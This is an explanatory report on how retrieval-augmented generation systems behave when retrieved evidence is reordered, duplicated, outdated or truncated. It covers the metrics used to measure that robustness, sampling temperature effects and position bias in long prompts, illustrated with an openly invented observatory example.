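# Robustness of retrieval-augmented generation to perturbed evidence: shuffled ranks, near-duplicate distractors and truncation

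## How does retrieved text reach a language model, and what can go wrong on the way?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by combining a search engine with a language model. The search engine finds passages relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. RAG lets a model answer from text that wasn't in its training data, such as a company's manuals or last month's filings.

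A search may rank the best passage third or return an old version of a page beside the current one, and a length limit may remove the sentence needed to answer the question. This report examines how such ordinary faults affect the model's answer. Deliberate attacks, in which someone plants false documents in the store, are a separate field.

### From document to prompt

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, or chunks, which the system stores and retrieves as units. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million separate passages of 100 words. Other systems split at paragraph and sentence breaks or where the topic seems to shift, and some slide a window along the text so that neighbouring passages overlap. *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026) compares nine such rules. Overlap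 makes it less likely that a boundary will separate related statements. If a condition is at the end of one passage and its consequence is at the start of the next, neither passage matches the question well, and both can score too low to be retrieved, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out.

When a question arrives, the retriever scores the passages against it. BM25, an older formula that needs no training, counts the words that the question and passage share and gives rare words more weight. An embedding retriever uses a trained network to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is then typically the inner product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. Which retriever works better depends on the questions. When Lewis and colleagues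 replaced their embedding retriever with BM25, accuracy on a set of search-engine queries fell from 44.0% to 31.8%, but BM25 was slightly more accurate on a fact-checking task whose claims contain many names.

Embedding models also have an input limit, often 512 tokens (words and word fragments). *Computing Embeddings*, the manual for the widely used Sentence Transformers library, gives this as about 300–400 English words. The library drops any text beyond the limit, so the end of a long passage doesn't affect its score.

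Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that scores the question and each passage together and re-sorts the best candidates. *Less can be More* (2026) describes the typical arrangement as an embedding retriever followed by a reranker, with the top k passages then going to the language model. The designer picks k, often 5 or 10.

Next, a program packs the chosen passages into the space the prompt allows. Retrievers are usually measured by recall, which counts whether they found the right passages, but Bala (2026) objects in *Recall Is Not Enough* that the model receives only what is left after packing. Among questions for which the retriever had found all the needed evidence, Bala's accuracy figures differed by a factor of 4.6 depending on whether the packed text still contained the answer.

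Finally the generator, the language model itself, writes an answer from the prompt. Here the original design differed from most of what followed. In one of their two versions, Lewis and colleagues had the generator work out the probability of an answer y to a question x from each passage z separately, and then added the results, weighted by the retriever's own probability for each passage:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top-k passages z

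The retriever's score therefore affected the answer directly, and the order of the passages could not matter, because a sum is the same in any order. When a system instead pastes the passages one after another into a single prompt, their order can matter, and the scores do not reach the model unless someone writes them into the prompt. Without the scores in the prompt, a changed score has an effect only if it changes which passages are included or their order.

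### One question, five passages

In an invented example, someone asks, "Who is the director of the Velmora Observatory in 2025?" and the retriever returns five passages.

| Passage | Score | Text | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | "Ines Calder has been director of the Velmora Observatory since March 2024." (staff page, 2025) | Gold passage |
| B | 0.82 | "Tomas Reeve has been director of the Velmora Observatory since March 2017." (staff page, 2021) | Outdated near-miss |
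| C | 0.79 | "Since March 2024, Ines Calder has been director of the Velmora Observatory." (newsletter, 2025) | Repeat of A |
| D | 0.64 | "The Velmora Observatory opens to visitors on Friday evenings." | Same topic |
| E | 0.61 | "The main telescope of the Velmora Observatory dates from 1931." | Same topic |

A gold passage contains or supports the correct answer, which here is Ines Calder. A distractor looks relevant but does not support that answer. Passages B, D and E are distractors. B is the most dangerous because it was true when it was written and matches A almost word for word, except in the details that decide the answer.

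A perturbation is a controlled change to this evidence while the question stays the same. Five kinds matter here:

- Shuffling puts the same passages in another order, say E, B, D, C, A, with nothing added or lost.
- Rescoring changes the numbers. If B rises to 0.84 it moves ahead of A; if all five scores rise by 0.05, the prompt stays exactly as it was.
- Adding a near-miss means giving the model B where it previously had only the other four, so that two names now compete.
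- Adding a repeat means giving it C, a second mention of Calder with no new information.
- A cut after the first passage leaves A and does no harm, but if B has moved ahead of A, the same cut leaves only Reeve.

### Everyday causes

Rebuilding the index, the data structure that makes a large store searchable, usually doesn't change the order in which embedding search returns passages. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and colleagues (2025) built each of several index types five times from the same vectors with fixed random seeds, and got the same passages in the same order every time.

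Word-based search can rank tied documents differently each time the index is rebuilt. In *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, Lin and Yang (2018) used the search engine Lucene to build five indexes of each of several collections, then ran identical queries on all five. Documents with exactly equal scores changed places between builds because Lucene breaks ties by an internal number that depends on the order in which parallel processes added the documents. Averaged over many queries, search quality changed only in the third or fourth decimal place. But in the occasional case where a question's gold passage ties with a near-miss at the cutoff, the tie-break decides which one the model gets. Small numerical changes may also reorder near-ties. Wang and colleagues found that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers shifts an embedding by a distance of about 0.0006, which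 is too little to swap A and B above but may be enough to swap two passages whose scores agree to three decimals.

Deliberate changes have much larger effects. Two embedding models in the comparison by Wang and colleagues shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 documents on average, and ranked the shared ones quite differently. Adding documents had a smaller effect. After the team added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920, roughly 20% of the old top 50 dropped out and the rest kept exactly the same order. Both results are expected, because the new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged index and adding them does not change any old document's score. But they suggest that a pure shuffle is fairly rare in practice, and that passages are more often replaced than just reordered. Changing the reranker comes closest to a pure shuffle, because the reranker re-sorts a list that the retriever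 has already produced. *Less can be More* proposes varying the number of reranked candidates with server load, so the same question could get a different order at a busy hour.

Near-misses come from old document versions that nobody removed. For *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) wrote 100 questions about 34 versioned software documents. One asks how stable a certain function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming platform. Ordinary retrieval returned the pages for versions 14, 15 and 16, and version 16 marks the function as deprecated. A plain RAG system answered 58% of all the questions correctly. It got 11 of the 20 questions about the content of a specific version right (55%), while the totals imply 35 of the 40 other content questions (87.5%). The size of this gap is uncertain because 20 questions is a small sample and the two groups also differ in other ways.

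*Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) lists duplicate documents, overlap between passages, and boilerplate such as headers and legal notices as sources of repeated text. Overlap protects against bad passage boundaries, but Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Self-Conditioned Positional HNSW for Overlap-Aware Retrieval in Chunked-Document RAG Systems*, warn that it often leads to a top-k containing neighbouring passages that repeat each other and use up the prompt. They ran no controlled comparison of this effect.

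How often facts are repeated across passages depends heavily on the collection. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) measured the share of facts in a passage that also appear in another passage, and found 63.2% in company financial reports, 49.7% in patents, 25.1% in the US legal code and 1.4% in Wikipedia. Most of the standard test questions come from Wikipedia, so experiments that use them with their natural passages will hardly ever include repeated facts, even if such repeats are common in a bank's own system.

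Retrieved text is cut when it exceeds a length limit, and that limit can be low. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, defaults to about 4,000 tokens on machines with smaller graphics cards, according to its *Context length* documentation. Ten passages of 512 tokens exceed that. Systems differ in how they cut the text. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes a setting that drops the least relevant passages until the rest fit. Two of the memory systems in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) keep only the beginning of the text and don't indicate that anything is missing, while another set-up in that paper keeps both ends and inserts a marker at the gap.

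Text is sometimes cut because of a bug. An earlier version of the search engine in *post-graph-rag* (2026) added passages until one was too big for the remaining space, and then stopped. If the first passage was too big, the search channel it came from contributed nothing to the prompt, and no retrieval metric showed the loss. Conversation records in one common test set run to about 14,000 characters each, which is enough to exceed the 2,000-token limit that version set for documents.

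### What the model knows without the passages

A language model also carries information from its training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested it in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* by asking questions with no supporting text. They compared the task to a closed-book exam, and a model's answer without passages is called its closed-book answer.

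A language model can answer many questions without retrieved text. In the comparison by Lewis and colleagues, a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters answered 34.5% of the Natural Questions set correctly, against 44.5% for their RAG system, which used a far smaller generator. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the RAG system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the retrieved text.

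Parametric knowledge also goes out of date. When Roberts and colleagues asked their model for the secretary of state for Northern Ireland, it named James Brokenshire, but the answer key listed his successor, Karen Bradley. Suppose the generator in the observatory example finished training in 2022. Its closed-book answer would be Tomas Reeve. If it also gives that name with all five passages in the prompt, the reply alone doesn't show whether the name came from passage B or the training data.

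In an early experiment on this problem, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked their system who held each office, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date. The system named the right leader about 70% of the time when the copy matched the date in the question and 12% or less when it didn't, so in this case the answers followed the documents. That generator was small by present standards. *NanoKnow* (2026) found, within one family of small models, that the larger ones answered more questions without a passage and gained relatively less from one containing the answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) likewise reports significant gains from retrieval for smaller models.

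### Question sets and marking

Four public question sets recur in these experiments:

- Natural Questions consists of real web-search queries, each with a Wikipedia article that contains the answer. Its usual test portion has 3,610 questions, by the count in *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022).
- TriviaQA collects questions from quiz-league websites, with 11,313 in the test portion.
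- HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Researchers speak of "hops", and Cho and Lee define their number as the number of distinct facts that the retriever must find together.
- SQuAD is a reading test in which each question comes with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer.

Exact match, one of four common ways to mark a reply, requires the reply to be identical to the reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". This is unfairly strict. Roberts and colleagues hand-checked 150 replies to Natural Questions that exact match had marked wrong, and judged that only 62% were real errors. Of the rest, 20 were correct but worded differently ("April 15th" for "April 15"), 20 were correct but missing from the answer key, and 17 depended on a date or article that the question left out.

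Substring match counts a reply as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. In an example from *Stable-RAG* (2026), a model's reply to one question changed after further training from "1913." to "introduced in April 1913." If the reference is "1913", exact match scores the first reply as correct and the second as wrong, while substring match scores both as correct. This difference is serious for experiments that count changed answers. But substring match can also accept wrong answers. If the reference is "Ines Calder", the reply "Tomas Reeve, who preceded Ines Calder" would count as correct.

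F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the reference is "Ines Calder" and the reply is "The director is Ines Calder", the reply has four words after the article is removed, and two of them match. P is then 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is only 0.67, although the reply is fully correct. Papers still use F1 regularly, for instance *Less is More for RAG* (2026).

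The fourth way is to have another language model judge whether the reply means the same as the reference. This method can handle paraphrases, but the judge can be wrong. Huwiler and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge and reviewed its verdicts by hand, which is feasible for 100 questions but much less so for the 11,313 in TriviaQA.

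## How is robustness to changed evidence measured?

A robustness test compares a system's scores on the same questions before and after a change to the retrieved passages. The easiest way is to compare average accuracy, but this can hide most of the changes in individual scores because gains and losses cancel out.

Suppose a system answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After a shuffle it loses 100 of those answers, and it gets 100 others right that it had got wrong before. Accuracy is 70% both times, although 200 answers flipped. With l losses and g gains among N questions,

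change in accuracy = (g − l) / N

flip rate = (g + l) / N

The flip rate can't be smaller than the change in accuracy, but it can be far larger. The extra flips matter to a bank whose staff ask the same question on two days and get different answers, though they may not matter to someone who only wants a good total score on a quiz.

The number of flips also affects how easily chance could explain a change in accuracy. If flips in both directions are equally likely, g − l will typically differ from zero by about √(g + l). Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls by two points. If that comes from 60 losses and 40 gains, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. With 260 losses and 240 gains, it would do so more than one time in three.

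### The three metrics of Cao and colleagues

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, scored robustness question by question. The team, from Bloomberg and the University of Michigan, thought earlier work relied too much on artificial noise and wanted to measure how models perform on what a retriever actually returns.

They took 500 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA, whose questions need information from several sources. The passages came from a June 2024 copy of Wikipedia, split at blank lines into 20 million pieces. They used two retrievers, BM25 and an embedding model called BGE, and gave the generator 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 passages. They put each set of passages into the prompt in three orders: as ranked, reversed, and shuffled at random. They included the reversed order because some designers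 want the best passage at the end of the prompt, closest to the answer. The random order imitates an unknown reranker. They also asked every question without passages.

The evaluation covered eleven models, from a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, judged whether each reply agreed with the reference answer.

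Let f(q, k, o) be the mark, 1 or 0, for a reply to question q with k passages in order o, and let f(q, 0) be the mark without passages. The no-degradation rate (NDR) measures how often retrieval does no harm:

NDR = share of all combinations (q, k, o) in which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)

There are 1,500 × 6 × 3 = 27,000 combinations of question, size and order for each retriever. Suppose a model's closed-book answer correctly names Ines Calder as director of the Velmora Observatory. If the model still names her in 15 of the 18 combinations of size and order, this question contributes 15/18, or 0.83. If its closed-book answer is Tomas Reeve, the question contributes 1 whatever the model answers later, because its original answer was already wrong.

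Retrieval size robustness (RSR) measures how often a larger set of passages does at least as well as every smaller one:

RSR = share of all combinations (q, kᵢ, o), leaving out the smallest size, in which f(q, kᵢ, o) ≥ f(q, kⱼ, o) for every smaller size kⱼ

If the marks at the six sizes are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, only the third size fails, and the question scores 4/5. If they are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, every size after the second fails, and the question scores 1/5. That is lower than the score of a model that never finds the right answer, which gets 5/5.

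Retrieval order robustness (ROR) uses the standard deviation σ of the marks across orders. For marks between 0 and 1 the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so doubling it gives a number between 0 and 1:

ROR = average over all pairs (q, k) of 1 − 2σ(q, k)

All eleven models scored above 80% on every metric, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues call this "surprisingly high retrieval robustness" and conclude that designers needn't worry too much about the number or order of passages. They add that the remaining 10% could be a problem in high-stakes fields. Models with similar accuracy also differed in robustness. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about as many questions correctly as GPT-4o and o3-mini, but less consistently.

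Larger models were more accurate but sometimes less robust. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for instance, had a higher combined score than the version with 70 billion. The difference came mainly from NDR, and Cao and colleagues explain it by the larger models' better closed-book answers, which give retrieval more to spoil. The arithmetic supports this. With marks of 0 and 1,

NDR = 1 − (closed-book accuracy × share of those correct answers that retrieval spoils)

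Suppose a small model answers 20% of questions correctly without passages, and retrieval makes 30% of those answers wrong. Its NDR is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. A large model answers 50% correctly without passages, and retrieval makes only 20% of those answers wrong, but its NDR is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. The large model loses a smaller share of its correct answers but has a lower NDR, so it looks less robust. Comparisons of models of different sizes should therefore also include the share of correct closed-book answers that retrieval makes wrong.

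A more basic weakness of the three metrics is that a model could get every question wrong in every condition and still score 100% on all of them. The scores are therefore hard to interpret without accuracy, which Cao and colleagues also report. Wikipedia passages rarely share facts, so the scores are weak evidence of robustness when a document store contains many repeats.

### What an order score of 0.90 means

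An ROR of 0.90 sounds as if 90% of something is fine, but the scale is less direct than that. With three orders and marks of 0 and 1, only two scores are possible for each pair of question and k. If all three marks agree, the standard deviation is 0 and the pair scores 1. If one mark differs from the other two, the standard deviation is √(2/9) = 0.471 and the pair scores

1 − 2(0.471) = 0.057

This holds whether the model was right twice or only once. If a share s of the pairs flips, ROR = 1 − 0.943s, so an ROR of 0.90 means that about 10.6% of pairs flipped, and an ROR of 0.80 means that about 21.2% did.

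With 1,500 questions and six sizes, there are 9,000 pairs for each retriever, so 10.6% is about 955 pairs. The score doesn't show how many different questions these pairs involve. The share of unstable questions could be anywhere from 10.6%, if the same questions flip at every size, to 64%, if each flips at only one size. A designer who has settled on k = 10 would want the flip rate at that size, not the average across all six.

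Some of the flips may also be marking errors. The team compared their Llama judge with GPT-4o on 2,000 samples, and the two agreed 93% of the time. Suppose each judge marks 3.5% of replies wrongly at random, which would produce about that much disagreement. A model that gave the right answer in all three orders would then get mixed marks 10.1% of the time, and its ROR would be 0.90 even though none of its answers had flipped. This estimate of the error is probably too high, because a judge given nearly the same sentence three times is likely to repeat its mistake. But the possible error is as large as the effect, so a difference of a few points between two models that both score around 0.90 may not mean much.

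### How the number of orders changes the result

Three orders are a small fraction of those possible, since five passages can be ordered in 120 ways and ten in about 3.6 million. The more orders a researcher tries, the more likely at least one is to produce a wrong answer.

If a model answers wrongly 5% of the time in any order, independently of its answers in the others, the chance of at least one failure in n orders is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. ROR also falls as n grows, because most questions show no failure in three orders and get the maximum score, but testing more orders exposes failures in more of them.

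| Orders tried | Average accuracy | Questions with at least one failure | Expected ROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 14% | 0.87 |
| 6 | 95% | 26% | 0.80 |
| 24 | 95% | 71% | 0.65 |

The model is the same in every row. A paper that tested three orders could accurately report that it is fairly robust to those orders, while one that tested all 24 orders of four passages could accurately report that reordering causes failures on most questions.

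In practice, a question's results under different orders are correlated, because some questions are easy in any order and others fail in any order, so the true rise is smaller than the table shows. At the opposite extreme from the table, the same 5% of questions could account for all the failures by failing every time. The share of questions with a failure would then stay at 5% however many orders the researcher tried, and ROR would be 1 throughout. Real models must lie somewhere between these extremes, and finding out where requires trying more orders on at least some of the questions and measuring how fast the failures accumulate.

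Worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the answer is right in every order tried, has the same problem. For the model in the table, it is 86% over three orders and 29% over 24. Worst-case figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers tried the same number of orders and chose them in the same way. This also applies to the perturbation success rate that some experiments on passage order report. If a researcher searches for harmful orders instead of drawing them at random, the result is even further from what an ordinary user would see.

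Average accuracy is more useful when each user asks once and gets whatever order the system happens to produce. Worst-case accuracy is more useful when the system must give everyone the same answer, or when a single wrong reply would have serious consequences. Reporting both, along with the number of orders tested, requires no extra runs.

### Business and policy documents

Company filings and government reports may be a harder test than Wikipedia, since models are less likely to know their contents from training. One benchmark uses 527 recent documents: company filings, OECD surveys of national economies, and reports by recipients of US housing funds. Software extracted facts from them, linked the facts into chains, and wrote 48,295 questions that each take one or more facts to answer.

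Nine models then answered 6,000 of these questions under three kinds of change: a reworded question, altered documents, and the results of real retrievers. The scoring gives credit for staying correct or recovering. Overall robustness ranged from 0.42 to 0.57, well below the Wikipedia scores, but the two sets of scores aren't on the same scale. The three Wikipedia metrics give a full score for consistent failure, which this scoring doesn't, so some of the gap would exist even if the models behaved identically.

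Systems were less robust on questions that needed several facts in most domains and under most changes, especially with smaller models. One would expect this, because if two needed facts each independently survive a perturbation 90% of the time, both survive only 81% of the time. But some of the finer comparisons rest on very few questions. One type of multi-fact question has only 24 test items in the finance part, so a single answer moves its score by about four points.

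The benefit of model size was less clear. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.54 and the 8-billion version 0.43, but Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters narrowly beat the 32-billion version, and GPT-4.1-nano beat the larger GPT-4.1-mini. Seven of the nine models got the lowest of their three scores with altered documents, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini got theirs with real retrieval results.

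The scoring may have counted some near-misses as correct. A reply that didn't contain the reference answer still counted as correct if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the reference was above 0.9. This helps with paraphrases, but two sentences that differ only in a year can also have very similar embeddings, and the year may be what matters in a test of changed evidence.

### Sampling temperature

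A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then usually picks a token at random, with better-scoring tokens more likely. The temperature T controls how much chance enters. For a token v with logit l(v), the probability is

p(v) = exp(l(v) / T) / Σ exp(l(i) / T), summed over all tokens i

At a temperature near 0 the model almost always picks the token with the highest logit. At higher temperatures it picks lower-scoring tokens more often.

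Sampling temperature affects measured robustness because a perturbation can make the right answer less likely while leaving it the most likely one. For example, if a model is choosing between two names, a near-miss passage might reduce the right name's logit advantage from 4 to 2. At a temperature near 0, the output doesn't change, because the right name still has the higher logit. At T = 1, the chance of the wrong name rises from 1.8% to 11.9%, and at T = 2 it rises from 11.9% to 26.9%. The measured effect of the same change in evidence is therefore zero, 10 or 15 percentage points, depending on a setting unrelated to retrieval.

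Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab (2025) tested for this interaction in *TempPerturb-Eval*. They used 600 HotpotQA questions, half of which compare two things and half of which require the model to identify one thing to find another. In the baseline condition, the model received all the sentences that support the answer. In the other conditions, they replaced some of these sentences with irrelevant ones from the same article, deleted some, or masked the names in them. They tested five models at a range of temperatures up to 2 and ran each prompt three times in each condition.

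Higher temperatures made the perturbations more damaging. GPT models declined sharply once the temperature reached 1.4, while Llama models began to decline at 0.6, but more gradually. DeepSeek's reasoning model hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues recommend it where stable performance across temperatures matters, but the results would look the same if the service ignored the temperature setting, so this needs to be checked before anyone relies on them.

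The practical importance of the upper temperature range is doubtful. At a temperature of 2, some replies contained random tokens, bits of code and mixed languages, and few people would run a question-answering service at that setting. At 0.6, a more relevant setting, the models did better but still gave partial answers, made occasional factual errors, or replied that the document didn't contain the information.

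Whether an abstention is a failure depends on what the passages still contain. If the experimenter has deleted half of the supporting sentences, abstaining may be the best available response. Zhou and colleagues compared each reply with a full-sentence version of the reference answer using BERTScore, which uses a trained network to measure how similar two texts are. An abstention scores low because it is quite unlike the reference sentence, while a fluent sentence with the wrong name may well score higher. The reported decline therefore includes both errors and reasonable abstentions.

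The experiment also tests only the generator. The team perturbed hand-picked supporting sentences and, as they acknowledge, used no retriever. This makes causes easier to separate but doesn't show how often a real search would produce such damaged evidence.

### What a sound test controls for

Models can answer the same prompt differently from run to run, so a test needs repeated runs on unchanged evidence. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time with the evidence in one order and 75% of the time in another, two runs with different orders will disagree in 27.5% of cases. But two runs with the same order will also disagree in 9.5% of cases for the first order and 37.5% for the second, an average of 23.5%. The change of order therefore adds only four percentage points. In general, if the chances of a right answer are p₁ and p₂, the excess is (p₁ − p₂)². Without the repeated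 runs, a researcher would attribute all 27.5% to the order. Setting the temperature to 0, as in the tests on business and policy documents, should remove most of this variation, but it also hides cases where the right answer becomes less likely but the model still gives it.

A run without any passages (a closed-book run) is equally necessary, because retrieval can lower scores, even for recent models. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 64.2 on a set of reasoning problems from the instructions alone, but 53.7 when it also received a document set that mixed relevant material with noise. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 49.3 to 40. According to the paper, models often abandon a workable line of reasoning from memory when they receive documents, and then fail to build a new one from the documents. An experiment that compared only clean and noisy document sets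 would have missed these drops. The closed-book run also identifies questions that a model can answer without passages. A stable answer to one of these may mean only that the passages made no difference, and checking this takes further tests, such as removing the evidence.

Prompt length needs to stay the same across conditions. In the observatory example, adding the outdated passage B to the other four introduces a competing name, lengthens the prompt and pushes later passages further down, any of which could cause a drop in accuracy. A cleaner test replaces passage D, which is about visiting hours, with B and pads or trims the text to keep the total length the same. RSR has no such control. Between 5 and 100 passages, the prompt grows roughly twentyfold and becomes more likely to contain the answer. RSR is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a particular system should retrieve more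 passages, but a poor guide to why extra passages help or hurt.

Results can vary with the random shuffle or choice of distractors, so a test should use several seeds (the starting numbers for a random generator) and report how much the results vary between them. The sample of questions adds further uncertainty. For a flip rate of 10.6% at one value of k, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points either way with 1,500 questions and about 2.7 with 500. Asking the same 1,500 questions at six values of k gives 9,000 results, but these are less informative than results from 9,000 different questions, because a question that flips at one value of k is likely to flip at another.

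Finally, scoring shouldn't penalize longer answers. *When Context Overwhelms*, a comparison of retrieval with long prompts, reports exact match of 0.0 in every configuration because the reasoning models wrote long, multi-step replies. Those models would look perfectly robust on exact match alone, since a score of zero can't fall. Exact match can also record a false flip when changed evidence only leads a model to give the same answer in more words. If a judge model does the scoring, the hand-check should sample each condition, because the judge may handle clean replies well and hedged ones badly. Abstentions are best counted separately, so that a model that stops answering when its evidence disappears doesn't get the same score as one that makes up a name.

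## Does the order of the passages change the answer?

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Lost in the Middle* that changing the order of the passages often changed the answers given by the language models of the time. An ideal reader would give the same answer whatever the order.

### The lost-in-the-middle experiment

The team took 2,655 questions from Natural Questions and gave each model one gold passage among 9, 19 or 29 distractors. The distractors were the top-ranked search results that didn't contain the reference answer. The team then moved the gold passage to different positions in the list, keeping the other passages in the same order. They counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer.

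With 20 passages in the prompt, the percentages of correct replies were:

| Model | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |

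GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy is high when the gold passage comes first or last and low when it is in the middle. In a long prompt with the gold passage in tenth place, the model did worse than with no passages at all. Accuracy also fell with only ten passages, from 76.8% when the gold passage was first to 61.2% when it was fifth.

The other models differed a lot from GPT-3.5, whose result people usually cite. The accuracy of Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B varied by less than five points with the position of the passage containing the answer. LongChat's accuracy mostly fell as that passage moved away from the start, and hardly recovered towards the end.

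Further tests ruled out simple explanations for the U-shaped pattern. It remained when the team used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, though accuracy was higher. It also remained when they shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random. This change slightly lowered accuracy when the gold passage came first and slightly raised it elsewhere, so a small part of the advantage of first place may exist because models have learned that search results are usually ranked.

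In a separate test, the models had to look up a random code in a long list of paired codes. With 300 pairs, the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo got only 45.6% right when the target pair was in the worst position. It got all of them right when the request appeared both before and after the list, but repeating the request barely changed the results for questions about passages. Finding an exact match and choosing among passages that all look relevant therefore seem to be different problems, and a model that is good at lookup may still be sensitive to passage order.

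### What changed in later models

Developers soon began training models to reduce the effect. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024), for example, describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on invented questions whose answers could be anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

The shape of the curve also varies. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models mostly did best with facts near the end, and often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. *Lost at the End* (2026) reports that systems that answer questions about images favor early passages instead. Designers therefore can't assume that performance is worst when the facts are in the middle.

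Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage test on eight newer models, ranging from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to large models such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions for the gold passage was 6.8 points for the smallest model, 3.5 for the 8-billion version of Qwen3, and between 2.1 and 2.8 for the other six. Most models still did a little better with the gold passage at either end. Some gaps were larger in other languages. In Arabic, for instance, both DeepSeek models had gaps of just over six points.

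Gaps of two or three points may be partly chance, because each language had only 500 questions. If moving the gold passage flipped 5% of answers in random directions, the best and worst of five positions would typically differ by about 1.6 points even though no position was better than another.

DeepSeek's models had an almost flat curve in thinking mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which a model did better in thinking mode than in ordinary mode. On 25 of them, the ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting passages, and on 18 it had overlooked the most relevant passage. So thinking seems to help at least partly because the model compares the passages before choosing between them.

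The retest used easier distractors than the original. Li and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same dataset, whereas the 2023 experiment mainly used passages that a search had ranked highly. This difference can't explain the whole improvement, since the older models showed a U-shaped accuracy curve with random distractors too, but it may hide some of the remaining sensitivity to order.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) used hard distractors in *Make Position Uninformative*, but tested older models. Vicuna-7B, from 2023, answered 62.8% of questions correctly when the gold passage was first among 20, 51.3% when it was fifteenth and 63.5% when it was last. Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters also did worse when the gold passage was in the middle. Neither paper tests a frontier model against hard distractors, which would be the most informative test for a current commercial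 system.

Very long prompts are still a problem for some recent models. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of a set of maths problems when the problem came at the end of 64,000 tokens of filler, but only 8% when it was in the middle. Repeating the problem at the end brought the score back to 96%. Filler differs from retrieved passages, and five passages usually come to less than 1,000 tokens, so this result applies more to systems that paste in whole documents.

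### Why the same passages produce different internal states

Most current generators are decoder-only transformers. Such a model represents each token by a vector, called its hidden state, and updates the vector in a series of layers. In every layer an attention step mixes in information from other tokens. In simplified form,

new state of token i = old state + Σ a(i, j) · v(j), summed over all tokens j up to and including i

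Here v(j) is the information that token j contributes, and a(i, j) is the weight that token i gives it. The weights for each token i add up to 1, so more attention to one passage leaves less for the others.

The sum stops at i because of the causal mask, which lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. Suppose the prompt contains passage A, which names Ines Calder as director of the Velmora Observatory, followed by the outdated passage B, which names Tomas Reeve. The states for B can include information from A, but the states for A can't include information from B. If B comes first, this is reversed. The same two passages therefore get different states in the two orders, and the model generates its answer from those states.

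The causal mask also gives early text more ways to influence the answer. If five passages precede a question, information from the first passage can reach the question by six routes over two layers. It can move there directly in either layer, or move to one of the other four passages in the first layer and on to the question in the second. Information from the fifth passage has only the two direct routes. Over three layers, the first passage has 21 routes and the fifth has 3. These counts show how an early advantage can build up, but they don't measure influence, because the weights along the routes differ. Models also tend to give the first few tokens, called attention sinks, a large share of attention whatever their content. Ma and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, attribute this to the causal mask too.

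Position encodings, which mark where each token is, tend to favour recent text. ALiBi, the encoding used in MPT-30B, subtracts from each attention score a penalty that grows with the distance between the two tokens. Llama and Qwen models use rotary encodings, which rotate each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position, so the score depends on distance and tends to weaken as distance grows. This favours the last passage when the answer comes directly after it. The middle passages get neither this advantage nor the early one, which would produce a U-shaped curve of accuracy by position.

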